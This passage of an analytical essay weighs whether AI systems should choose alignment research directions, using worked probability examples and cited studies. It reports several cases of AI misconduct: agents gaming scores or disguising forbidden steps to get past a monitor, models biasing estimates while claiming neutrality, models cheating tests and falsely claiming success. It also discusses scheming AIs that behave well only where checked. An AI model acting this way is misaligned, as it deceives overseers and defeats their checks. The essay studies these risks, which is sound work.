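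Neither experiment tested the choice of research direction. People chose the failures and benchmarks and fixed the computing power for each attempt, and the agents chose only the methods. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. They also note that a new kind of failure may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents with nothing to improve. The title of their blog post on the same work, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits "well-characterized", although the result depends on the failures being well characterized.

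AI monitoring caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the monitor. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 from the reported results. The true number may be higher, since the monitoring may have missed some. Though few, these cases show that agents will sometimes pursue a score at the expense of what it is supposed to measure. An agent that also chose the benchmarks wouldn't need to cheat, because it could pick ones that its methods already passed.

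### When experiments finish faster than people can choose

Besides being biased, people are slow at directing research, and they would be slow even if their taste were perfect. Chen and colleagues' agents scored roughly 150 methods per failure in at most 48 hours, or about one every twenty minutes. A researcher who works eight hours a day and needs an hour to study each result and choose the next experiment would make 16 choices in that time.

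She could let the processors sit idle between choices, which would waste most of the computing power. She could choose 150 experiments in advance, but then the last one couldn't use anything learned from the first. Or she could let the agents choose. This creates pressure to hand over choices even if the agents' taste is no better than hers, because a decent choice made now can be worth more than a good one made tomorrow.

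The pressure is much weaker for questions than for methods. If a team takes up a new question once a month, it has time to spend a few days choosing it. But if agents finish a month's project in two days, the team needs about fifteen new questions a month, along with benchmarks that somebody has checked. People then either slow the work down or start approving questions and benchmarks without properly reviewing them.

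Human slowness could matter less, and research taste more, as problems get harder. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days, and they expect researchers to need many long runs to observe them. When a run takes two weeks, a day spent choosing it adds little delay and can keep researchers from wasting the two weeks on a bad choice.

### One chooser or many

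A defender of human direction can reply that all of this compares individual judges, while no single person directs alignment research. A reviewer who dislikes novel ideas does less harm if the applicant can take the proposal to someone else who likes them. On this view, we should compare a community of researchers, with its rivalries and separate budgets, to a population of copies of the same AI.

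Philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990) that a scientific community can do better when its members divide among rival approaches than when they all pursue the most promising one. For example, ten researchers trying to detect concealed aims in a model may do better by splitting between interpretability and honesty tests if each extra person on an approach contributes less than the last and the two approaches succeed or fail independently.

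| Researchers on interpretability / honesty tests | Chance interpretability works | Chance honesty tests work | Chance at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 60% | – | 60% |
| 6 / 4 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 0 / 10 | – | 40% | 40% |

Interpretability is a better bet than honesty tests, and if all ten researchers know this and act on it, the field has a 60% chance of success. If four of them wrongly believe that honesty tests are better, their mistake raises the chance to 65%, or 1 − (0.5 × 0.7).

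Kitcher also saw that ambition can produce a similar split even when nobody makes a mistake. When all ten researchers work on interpretability, each has about a 6% chance of getting the credit. If someone working alone on honesty tests would have a 12% chance, an ambitious researcher has reason to switch. With six on one approach and four on the other, everyone's chance is about 8%, and nobody has much reason to move again. Copies of an AI would not have this incentive to spread out unless somebody gave it to them.

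A capable AI could do this arithmetic and assign four copies to honesty tests, so a single AI directing research can still pursue more than one approach. But this depends on its estimates being right. If it mistakenly gives honesty tests no chance of working, it will assign no copies to them, and the copies are likely to agree with that decision.

Suppose an unusual project deserves a try. The AI would recognise this 70% of the time, and each of ten human team leads only 20%. If the leads judge independently and each can start a project, the chance that at least one of them starts this one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. In this respect, the ten leads direct the field better than the AI, even though each has much worse taste in projects.

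The ten leads would probably also start more bad projects, and the harm from those might outweigh the benefit. Real researchers also aren't independent, since they read the same papers and talk to each other. If ten leads are equivalent to only five independent judges, their chance falls to 67%, slightly below the AI's. Azoulay and colleagues' findings suggest that one dominant figure can reduce a field's variety for as long as he or she is active. An AI that directed a whole field could have the same effect indefinitely, because it would never have to retire.

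Chen and colleagues' agents did tend to converge on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The shared leaderboard may have encouraged this, and on two other failures the agents switched approach when something else scored better. The convergence did no visible harm, as agents that explored more widely didn't get better scores. But these problems gave quick feedback, so an agent could soon tell when an approach wasn't working. Putting everyone on the same approach is riskier in a field where it takes years to find out whether it works.

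The individual human ideas were no more original than the agents' winning methods. An AI judge gave the human ideas novelty scores of 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, and the agents' methods 39 and 42. When Chen and colleagues made the agents discard anything the judge rated too familiar, the winning methods scored 64 and 66 for novelty and did as well or better on the benchmarks. In a separate audit, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Researchers can therefore push copies of an AI towards less obvious methods, but this is still narrower than the disagreement in a human field, where people differ over which problems are worth solving.

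## Better by whose priorities

The second premise is that the AI's taste is better by priorities we endorse. How much a difference in priorities matters depends on how someone choosing a project combines priorities with forecasts.

*What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) divides scientific work into producing ideas, deciding which ones to pursue, and accepting results as knowledge. Scientists have to be selective about what they pursue because, as the philosopher C. S. Peirce wrote, hypotheses come in "an overwhelming flood", while checking each one takes time, energy and money. Choosing well requires forecasting a project's chance of success, p, and judging how much its result would be worth if it succeeded, v. If all projects need the same resources and a failed one is worth nothing, the best choice is the project with the highest p × v.

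### Three projects

Suppose a team has enough computing power for one project this quarter. Project A would search a model's internals for hidden aims. Project B would build an honesty test that works on newer models. Project C, which the team sees as housekeeping, would remove text written by older models from the team's training data.

| Project | True chance of success (p) | Worth by human priorities (v) | p × v by human priorities | p × v for an AI that values C at 10 |
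|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 9.0 |

The team wrongly puts A's chance of success at 0.1. That makes A seem worth 1.0, so the team chooses B and gets 1.5. An AI with exact forecasts and the team's priorities would choose A and get 2.0. People who defend letting AI direct the research have this case in mind, and in it the AI's better forecasting is a gain with no loss.

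Suppose the AI's forecasts are still exact and it agrees with the team about A and B, but it values C at 10. It chooses C, which is worth 0.45 to the team, less than a third as much as the team's own flawed choice.

Better forecasting can leave people worse off even when only one of the AI's priorities differs from theirs. Suppose the same AI had badly underestimated C's chance of success, at 0.15. C would then have scored 1.5, the AI would have chosen A, and the team would have got 2.0. Correcting that forecast lowers the team's result by 1.55, so the accurate forecast contributed to the damage along with the odd priority.

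Many differences in priorities do no harm. If the AI valued C at 2, four times what the team does, C would score 1.8 and the AI would still choose A. Its choice would change only if it valued C above about 2.2. Overvaluing a project is most dangerous when the project is likely to succeed, because p multiplies the error.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, a machine's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the optimisation converges, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, because the machine can always gain by moving resources from an omitted feature to one in its objective. In one example, a designer of online recommendations cares about four things but puts only two in the objective. The designer's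 overall utility rises at first, then falls as the machine keeps optimising. A laboratory that rewarded an AI director for only two of the four kinds of safety result it wanted could likewise expect early gains, followed by a decline as the other two kinds lost all their resources.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes. They conclude that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent brings about catastrophe, although random or simple behaviour would have been safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

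Both results support the example's main point, that skill can make a wrong objective more harmful. They provide little evidence of how much harm an AI research director would do, because the models involve very powerful optimisation of a fixed objective, while an AI that allocates a laboratory's processors has far fewer options. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better if they keep updating the objective, which a laboratory can do as long as it notices what the objective leaves out.

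### How priorities enter without deceit

An AI can value C at 10 without having a hidden agenda, because developers can give it that priority unintentionally, most obviously through training. If they reward a model for predicting citations, as Tong and colleagues did, it learns to treat attention as a measure of worth.

Training on approval has a similar effect. Developers commonly train models to give answers that human raters prefer, and the raters may be neither alignment researchers nor the people alignment research serves. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that this training pulls a model's ideas towards consensus. They asked twelve leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses in two fields and found that the answers converged. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because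 the models also learned from much of the same text.

A model can also pick up tendencies from another model. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a student model acquired a teacher model's tendency after training only on number sequences the teacher produced. Nobody could have seen the tendency by reading the numbers. If research priorities spread this way, a laboratory that trains each model on its predecessor's output could pass on a priority that no one chose.

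Another source is a preference for what is easy to measure. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, in which an institution measures what it easily can, ignores the rest, and eventually treats the rest as unimportant or even non-existent. Machine learning is prone to it because training needs a numerical score. Project C produces a count of the documents removed, while project A may produce only an argument about what a model is doing.

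*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) provides some evidence of this. It describes 1,000 research ideas generated by an automated research system, The AI Scientist v2, after its prompt had listed the highest known scores on various benchmarks. In the 350 ideas that named benchmarks, the system tended to choose those on which existing methods already scored highly. Choosing easy benchmarks makes success more likely, so it could be mistaken for good forecasting, but a high score on an easy benchmark is often worth little.

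Human scientists may drift the same way when they adopt AI tools. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared research that used AI with research that didn't. The published version covers 41.3 million papers, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists studied collectively. People still chose the topics, so the study shows at most what the tools encourage.

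AI can also widen a field. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with a known structure. AlphaFold made neglected proteins easier to study, and researchers moved towards them. Whether AI narrows or widens a field seems to depend on which projects it makes easier.

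The most far-reaching priority may be the definition of success. Suppose one AI counts alignment as solved when a model passes every test of its behaviour. After the model passes, that AI would see almost no value in project A. Another AI counts alignment as solved only when people can explain why the model behaves as it does, and it would give A most of the budget. The two could disagree this much even if both were honest and agreed on every forecast. If people instruct an AI to "solve alignment" without saying which definition they mean, they leave it to fill in much of v for itself.

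### When priorities leak into forecasts

To address this, people could judge v themselves and ask the AI only for p. This works if the AI's forecasts don't depend on its preferences, but *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that they often do.

In one test, Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other, but still asked for the most accurate number. They set the threshold at each model's median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. The Claude models often kept revising their estimates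 until they crossed the threshold, while writing in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet.

In a more realistic test, models estimated how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering another AI company. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some companies' models play down their own developer's controversies, though it found no evidence of this for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

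Betley and colleagues built these tasks to reveal bias, and they note that many effects are small. A low score may also mean only that a model cares less about the good cause or its developer. Still, an AI that wanted the team to choose C might underrate A and B without anyone intending it, perhaps not even the AI.

People who keep v for themselves still have some protection. In the example, the AI can steer the team away from A by reporting its chance as 14% instead of 20%, but the team will then choose B. To get the team to choose C, the AI would have to report about 4% instead of 20% for A and 14% instead of 50% for B. Errors that large are easier to catch, and a modest bias mainly affects choices between options that are already close.

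### What models favour

No published study appears to have measured which alignment topics AI models favour when forecasts are held equal, or tested whether models undervalue research that could limit their autonomy or lead to their replacement. This is a serious gap because an AI has a potential conflict of interest when it decides how much to spend on, for example, reliable ways to shut AI systems down.

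The closest evidence on alignment comes from Baig and colleagues, who found that models' ratings of a safety proposal's importance hardly tracked researchers' preferences. This suggests that models and researchers judge proposals differently, but it doesn't show which topics the models would fund.

Other fields offer better evidence that models favour some topics. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two models score 73,489 articles from fifteen life-science journals. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to work involving surveys, patients and students. Google's Gemma 3 27B favoured other topics, including machine learning. Real differences in quality might explain one model's preferences but not both, since the models scored the same articles, so at least one of them must be biased.

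Zhong and colleagues compared AI-written proposals with human papers in the field of automated research, labelling each document with the task it addressed. Human papers from 2026 covered 200 distinct tasks. The same number of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered only 36 when the agents had no assigned topic, but 192 when the agents were assigned topics and could see one another's proposals. The narrow focus was therefore largely a default that instructions could change, at least for this model in this field.

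On matters closer to models' own interests, researchers have mostly asked models what they prefer. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* asked 22 models how they would feel about changes to their own traits. Anthropic's models strongly preferred changes that would make them more aligned (correlations of 0.62 to 0.72), while xAI's Grok 4.1 showed almost no such preference (0.04). Most models also put alignment ahead of preserving their capabilities, but the Grok models did the reverse. A model's answers about itself may not predict how it would divide a research budget, but differences this large suggest that it could matter a great deal which AI directs the research.

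Researchers could measure the missing preferences with existing methods. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* makes models choose between pairs of people, companies or countries and turns the choices into a ranking. The same procedure would work for research topics. To test for self-interest, researchers could follow Betley and colleagues and show a model two versions of a proposal that differ only in whether it would restrict that model's successors or a competitor's. If the model scored the two versions differently, the difference would be hard to attribute to the forecasts.

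### When the AI's priorities may be better

Someone who favors letting AI direct the research can reply that the example unfairly assumes human priorities are correct. People also overvalue some results and neglect others, so an AI that disagrees with them may be right.

The field's recent history gives this reply some support. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Agent foundations, the most theoretical area, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 figures may rest on very few papers, and a smaller share of a growing field can still mean more work. But if the field's priorities were right in 2020, they are probably wrong now, unless the facts changed enough to justify the shift. The spread of chatbots explains much of the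 shift and may justify some of it.

"Human priorities" is also a simplification, since interpretability researchers, company executives and the public would each fill in the v column differently. An AI that values C at 10 may agree with some of these people and disagree with others.

Whether the AI's disagreement is an improvement depends partly on how the team responds when the AI explains itself. Suppose it tells the team that text from older models can pass hidden tendencies to new ones, and cites the experiment with number sequences. The team repeats the experiment on its own models and gets the same result. The researchers conclude that they had neglected a serious risk, and they now value C at 10, as the AI does. By their revised priorities, C is worth 9.0, and choosing B would have been a large mistake.

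In this case the AI's priorities were never misaligned, because they matched what the team would endorse once it knew the facts. Much of the dispute was about forecasts, since C's worth depended on how often tendencies spread and how much harm they would do. An AI that forecasts better than people will probably correct some of their valuations in this way. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, propose a suitable condition for accepting such corrections: people should adopt an AI's proposals "for reasons they can state" and keep real authority to reject them. The team meets this condition if the evidence, and not just the AI's skill at arguing, changed its mind.

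Suppose the team understands the argument, repeats the experiment and accepts all the AI's forecasts, but still values C at 0.5. The AI explains its ranking to other researchers and the public, but persuades nobody. The remaining disagreement is about weights, such as how much a small chance of disaster should count against a frequent but lesser harm. Heidari and Mohseni argue that facts alone don't settle which questions matter. If they are right, better forecasting gives the AI no special authority over these weights.

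Someone who still calls the AI's ranking better might mean that the AI gets more of what it values, which is true but gives the team no reason to follow the ranking. Or they might mean that people would agree with it if they could think for longer or follow a more complicated argument. That could be true, but these people have already heard the reasons and rejected them, so the claim needs other evidence, perhaps from earlier disputes in which people came to agree with the AI.

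Or they might mean that the ranking is correct by a moral standard that holds regardless of what anyone thinks. Philosophers disagree about whether such a standard exists. If it does, the AI could be right even if everyone disagreed with it, which raises the separate question of whether to hand moral decisions to AI. But being right wouldn't make the second premise true, because that premise requires priorities that we endorse. An AI that directed alignment research by a ranking no one accepted would be using the team's computing power for a purpose the team doesn't share, even if that purpose were admirable.

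Unless there is evidence that people would come to agree, the team can only call this AI better at forecasting. That is still useful, because if the AI's forecast for A is honest, the team can correct its own estimate from 0.1 to 0.2, choose A and get 2.0 without accepting the AI's view of C.

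## Whether better taste can be recognised

The third premise is that we have good grounds for believing the first two, namely that the AI has better taste and that we endorse its priorities. There is a short argument that nobody who has these grounds needs to cede direction. If people can check the AI's research choices, they can keep a veto, so they don't need to cede direction. If they can't check the choices, they don't know that the AI chooses better than they do, so they shouldn't cede it.

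This dilemma is a fair challenge to anyone in a hurry to hand over research direction, but neither half of it is quite true.

### Checking a choice and making one

The first half is most convincing when checking a choice is much easier than making it. Solving a sudoku can take an hour, while checking a finished one takes a minute. If research choices were like that, the AI could search through thousands of possible projects, and the team's lead would only have to check the one it proposed. She would get the full benefit of its taste and keep her veto.

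Some research choices are partly like that. When the AI proposes rerunning last year's honesty tests because they no longer work and three other teams rely on them, the lead can confirm both facts in an afternoon, even if she would never have thought to look. But these facts show only that the rerun is worth doing. To confirm that it is the best use of the month, she would have to compare it with the projects the AI rejected, which means redoing most of the AI's work.

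*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) summarises the sceptics' view that grading research may be only slightly easier than producing it. The example is a 2021 dispute between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano over how fast AI would take off. Many people who followed it couldn't tell who was right. The safety researchers in TASTE didn't find grading easy either. When they worked alone, they agreed with one another about as often as they would have by chance.

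People may not have time to check every choice, even when each check is easy. Suppose the AI makes forty choices a day and the lead has time to check two, picked at random without the AI knowing which. After twenty working days she has checked forty choices and found them all good. She can be fairly confident that fewer than about 7% of the other 760 are bad, although that could still mean fifty bad choices. She has also ceded those 760, because nobody looked at them before they took effect. So people may still have a reason to cede choices even when they can check any one of them and have decent evidence that the AI chooses well.

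People often rightly trust judgement they can't check, which the second half of the dilemma doesn't account for. They base that trust on results. A club chess player can see that a computer wins without being able to explain why its moves are good, and a hospital can count how many of a surgeon's patients recover even if the patients can't assess the surgeon's technique. Whether anyone can recognise better taste in alignment research therefore depends on whether results arrive in time and would expose bad priorities as well as bad forecasts.

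### Tasks that are hard to supervise

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the most detailed case for pessimism. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents works with people to align the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the next agent, which helps to assess its successor.

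Bowkis and colleagues worry about research that looks convincing but is wrong, even though nobody has sabotaged it. They suppose that the agents doing the research have no hidden objective. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next agent, since people would then at least know that they had failed.

They start by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

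Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. A task is hard to supervise when it lacks clear criteria and human judgement about it is also systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues focus on two such tasks: deciding how far test results from a safe, weak model apply to a dangerous one, and combining many uncertain findings into a single estimate. In a footnote they name a third, steering a body of research, which is very nearly the job of setting research direction. It involves judging whether individual directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

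Crisp tasks also involve fuzzy choices. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to put the model in, and how to read an ambiguous response. A lead who delegates only crisp tasks still delegates many small judgements, and these affect the evidence she uses to make her own.

### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot

Human research also contains many errors. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed without good evidence that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. But Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot, and all five apply to an AI that chooses what to study.

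If developers train an AI on human approval, this optimisation pressure teaches it to avoid the errors that reviewers catch, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they miss. Suppose an AI writes twenty bad proposals a year, ten with obvious flaws that a research lead catches 90% of the time and ten with subtle flaws that she catches 10% of the time. She catches ten and misses ten. Training on her verdicts removes nine of the ten proposals with obvious flaws but leaves the others untouched. She now catches about two bad proposals a year and misses about nine. To her, the AI seems to write about 80% fewer bad proposals, but the number she misses has fallen by only 9%.

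AI systems also make alien mistakes, which reviewers don't know to look for. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, an agent builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not check for it. An AI director could similarly leave out a consideration so obvious that no human colleague would think to mention it.

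Agents produce more research than people can read carefully, and reviewers under pressure to keep up will miss more. Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to share blind spots, so a second copy's opinion is less reassuring than a second person's.

The last reason is that some good arguments may be too hard for people to understand. An AI might justify a project using concepts that no human has, or a pattern it has learned from more data than anyone could read. In that case, the lead can't find an error even with unlimited time.

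The evidence for these five reasons is thin so far. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes similar behaviour in ordinary use, where AI systems oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. These findings show that AI systems make errors that make their work look better than it is, but not that people miss those errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many are still fairly easy to catch.

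It also does not follow that people should prefer human research. An AI could make a tenth as many errors as a person even if a larger share of its errors went undetected. The argument is therefore compatible with the AI having better taste, but it bears on whether people could recognise that taste.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

People can also introduce undetected errors when they combine the evidence, even if every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the combined evidence is very strong. If they all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and the theory is wrong, they may all fail.

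The difference can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lead starts out thinking the next agent is as likely as not to be scheming. Each of ten studies has a 90% chance of a clean result if the agent isn't scheming and a 30% chance if it is, and all ten come out clean. If the studies are independent, each clean result triples the odds against scheming, which rise from even to about 59,000 to 1.

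Suppose there is a 5% chance that a theory behind all ten studies is false, and that if it is, any agent would pass them all. A scheming agent would then pass all ten about 5% of the time, almost always because the theory was false. An agent that wasn't scheming would pass them all about 38% of the time. The odds against scheming are therefore only about 7.6 to 1, or a 12% chance that the agent is scheming. The lead who assumed independence thinks the chance is about 0.002%.

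Whoever directs the research has a lot of influence over this number, because they choose which studies to run. An AI director that strongly believes one theory might, in good faith, fund ten studies that share an assumption and then present the results as overwhelming. A better portfolio would include a study that could show the theory to be false. But the lead has to recognise the shared assumption to notice that such a study is missing, and some assumptions are much harder to see than a shared method.

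She might have an agent pick out the few studies that matter most, so that there are fewer connections to miss. But she then has to trust the agent's judgement of importance, which is part of the taste she was trying to check.

### Feedback that is safe or direct

Science survives bad judgement because experiments eventually correct it. Physicists gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers may not be able to rely on this, because if they wrongly conclude that a very capable AI is safe, they may discover the mistake only after the developer deploys the AI.

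Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Someone training an AI to make money could score it on an imaginary trading account, then on a real one, then on the value of a whole company. Each measure is closer to the real goal and riskier than the one before, but even a failure at the last stage would be survivable. Benchmark scores also show, sooner or later, whether an idea for making AI more capable works. For alignment, the most direct test would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and see what happens. The safe tests, such as whether research looks good to human evaluators, may not measure what matters.

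Griffin recognises that how serious this is depends on how gradually AI improves. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, deploying one provides fairly direct evidence about the next, at a tolerable risk. But if a model can suddenly do something its predecessors couldn't, such as interfere with its own training, many earlier findings could stop applying at once.

Much of the feedback on research choices can be gathered safely, though. If the AI proposes an honesty test for newer models, the team will know within a few months whether the test works on them, but not whether passing it means much for a system capable enough to do serious harm. So ordinary results can show that an AI is good at forecasting which projects will succeed, but leave people unsure whether it is good at judging what their success is worth.

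### What a track record can show

Suppose the lead is 80% confident that an AI's priorities are sound. She gives it twenty research choices whose results she can check, and all twenty turn out well. How confident she should now be depends on how an AI with misaligned priorities would have done on the same choices. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × (chance of the record if priorities are sound ÷ chance of the record if they are misaligned)

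Confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose an AI with sound priorities makes a good choice 90% of the time. If a misaligned AI would also do so 90% of the time, the fraction is 1 and the lead should stay at 80%, even after two thousand good choices. If a misaligned AI would choose well only 80% of the time, each good choice multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. Twenty good choices multiply the odds by about 10.5, which brings them to 42 to 1 and raises her confidence to about 98%.

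| Chance that a misaligned AI makes each choice well | Confidence in sound priorities after 20 good choices out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 58% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 98% |
| 50% | over 99.99% |

A misaligned AI could even do better than a sound one on the choices people can check, for instance if its developers had rewarded it for pleasing them on those choices. A perfect record should then make the lead less confident in the AI, as the top row shows.

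She also won't know which row applies to her. Suppose she thinks a misaligned AI is equally likely to be one that chooses well 90% of the time or one that does so 80% of the time. Twenty good choices then raise her confidence that the AI is sound to 88%, and further successes can never raise it above 89%. A long enough record can rule out the 80% kind, but it can't distinguish the 90% kind from a sound AI.

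Choosing the right test cases helps more than adding more of them. The misaligned AI agrees with the team about everything except project C, the removal of text written by older models, which it values at twenty times what the team does. Whenever C isn't an option, it chooses exactly as a sound AI would, so twenty choices between interpretability and honesty tests reveal nothing about how it values C. But if it would get a choice that includes C right only 10% of the time, a single good decision there raises the lead's confidence that the AI is sound from 80% to 97%.

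It is hard to know which choices to offer. The lead can guess where some problems are likely, such as in research that would restrict the AI's own successors, and test for those. But the team had no reason to suspect a strange view about old training text. To detect priorities that nobody has thought of, the best she can do is vary the choices widely and hope that one of them reveals the problem.

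If a scheming AI could tell which of its choices people were going to check, it would choose well on those and follow its real preferences on the rest, so checking even a well-picked set would not expose it. Carlsmith argues that people need much higher standards of evaluation when scheming is possible, because sabotage can stay hidden long after a task ends and even in tests designed to tempt the AI into revealing itself.

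### Training for truth-seeking

Clymer's post responds to the "garbage-in, garbage-out" objection. The objection is that people want AI to do alignment research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so an AI trained on their judgements will repeat their bad opinions. Clymer replies that people only need to recognise when an AI is improving its beliefs in a sensible way, even if they don't know the right answers. The post compares graders to the sweepers in curling, who can't place the stone on the target but can help it keep gliding in the right direction.

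Developers would give agents research questions and score how they worked, including whether they changed their minds when the evidence changed and whether they identified the important uncertainties. To avoid rewarding agents for agreeing with the graders, the developers would choose questions on which the graders had no strong views, such as "How will student loan policies affect university enrollment?" rather than whether guns should be legal. They would train several agents in slightly different ways. When an important decision came up, the agents would research it for the equivalent of many human months, debate it, and give a combined answer.

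Clymer argues that people should defer to the AI's answer if it would be better than what they would have concluded on their own, and doesn't claim that it would always be right. This comparison is the right one for the first premise, and it avoids asking more of an AI than of a human research lead.

Clymer suggests testing whether the training has worked by withholding everything published after 2020, then checking whether the agents make better forecasts than people and discover the main results of later years. For alignment, developers could withhold research from 2020 to 2025 and see how much of it the agents rediscover. Like Wen and colleagues' comparisons of competing methods, this test relies on known results instead of experts' opinions.

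But the held-out test measures ability far more than priorities. An AI that greatly overvalued project C could still rediscover the main alignment results of the early 2020s if developers asked it to, because doing so requires skill but not the right priorities. The test probably belongs in the row of the table above where confidence stays at 80%. It would measure priorities better if the agents had to divide a limited budget among topics without knowing which ones counted towards the score.

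The test also gives no credit for an important discovery that everyone else missed, and neither do other measures based on what a field went on to do. To run the test, developers would have to train a capable model almost entirely on text from before 2021, which is expensive and leaves out much of what current models learn from.

Clymer also concedes that graders bring their politics and assumptions even to dull questions, so the agents will inherit some bias, but answers that agents can keep some human biases and still reach better conclusions than people would. Clymer's larger concession is that the method fails if the agents are seriously misaligned to begin with, or become so as their research gets harder. An agent that pursues approval will appear to seek the truth for as long as that earns approval. Developers would still have to rule out such misalignment by other means, which Clymer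 thinks should be the main focus of safety research.

One commenter on the post argued that AI systems could have confused goals, or goals that change with their surroundings, rather than being either earnest or conniving. Training that makes such systems look well behaved wouldn't determine how their goals develop. Another commenter pointed out that an AI may be able to tell original research from a problem whose answer people already know. If it can, good behaviour on known problems is weak evidence of how it will behave when doing original research. Restricting what the AI knows would help to hide the difference, but might also make it much less useful as a researcher.

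### Judging the output and the process

Carlsmith distinguishes between output-focused and process-focused evaluation of a piece of work. In output-focused evaluation, someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate reads it and tries to follow the physics. In process-focused evaluation, she looks into who wrote it and how carefully other physicists reviewed it.

The two usually work together. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detail counts as evidence only because the detective doubts that Bob could invent so much of it. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could easily make up an equally detailed story, so the alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a forty-page memo that anticipates every objection gives a research lead good evidence of careful thought if a colleague wrote it, but very little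 if it came from an AI that can write such a memo for any project.

Researchers judging a colleague's work know that the colleague is probably trying to get it right, but they may not know this about an AI. Carlsmith also uses this difference to answer a natural argument for optimism, which is that if human researchers could have solved alignment by themselves, they must be able to recognise a solution, and so they should be able to recognise an AI's solution too.

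Looking at how an AI did its work does help. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested whether an AI auditor could detect four kinds of flaw in automated research, such as reporting only the best of several test results. Half of the cases contained the flaw. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. For a research choice, the equivalent of the log is a list of the projects the AI considered and dropped, with its reasons. The proposal wouldn't contain these.

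The improvement from 51% to 74% is encouraging, but the auditor still made many errors. It was a small model from 2025, and the researchers had planted some of the flaws. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30% of sound cases. If only one project in ten were flawed, nearly four in five of its warnings would be false alarms.

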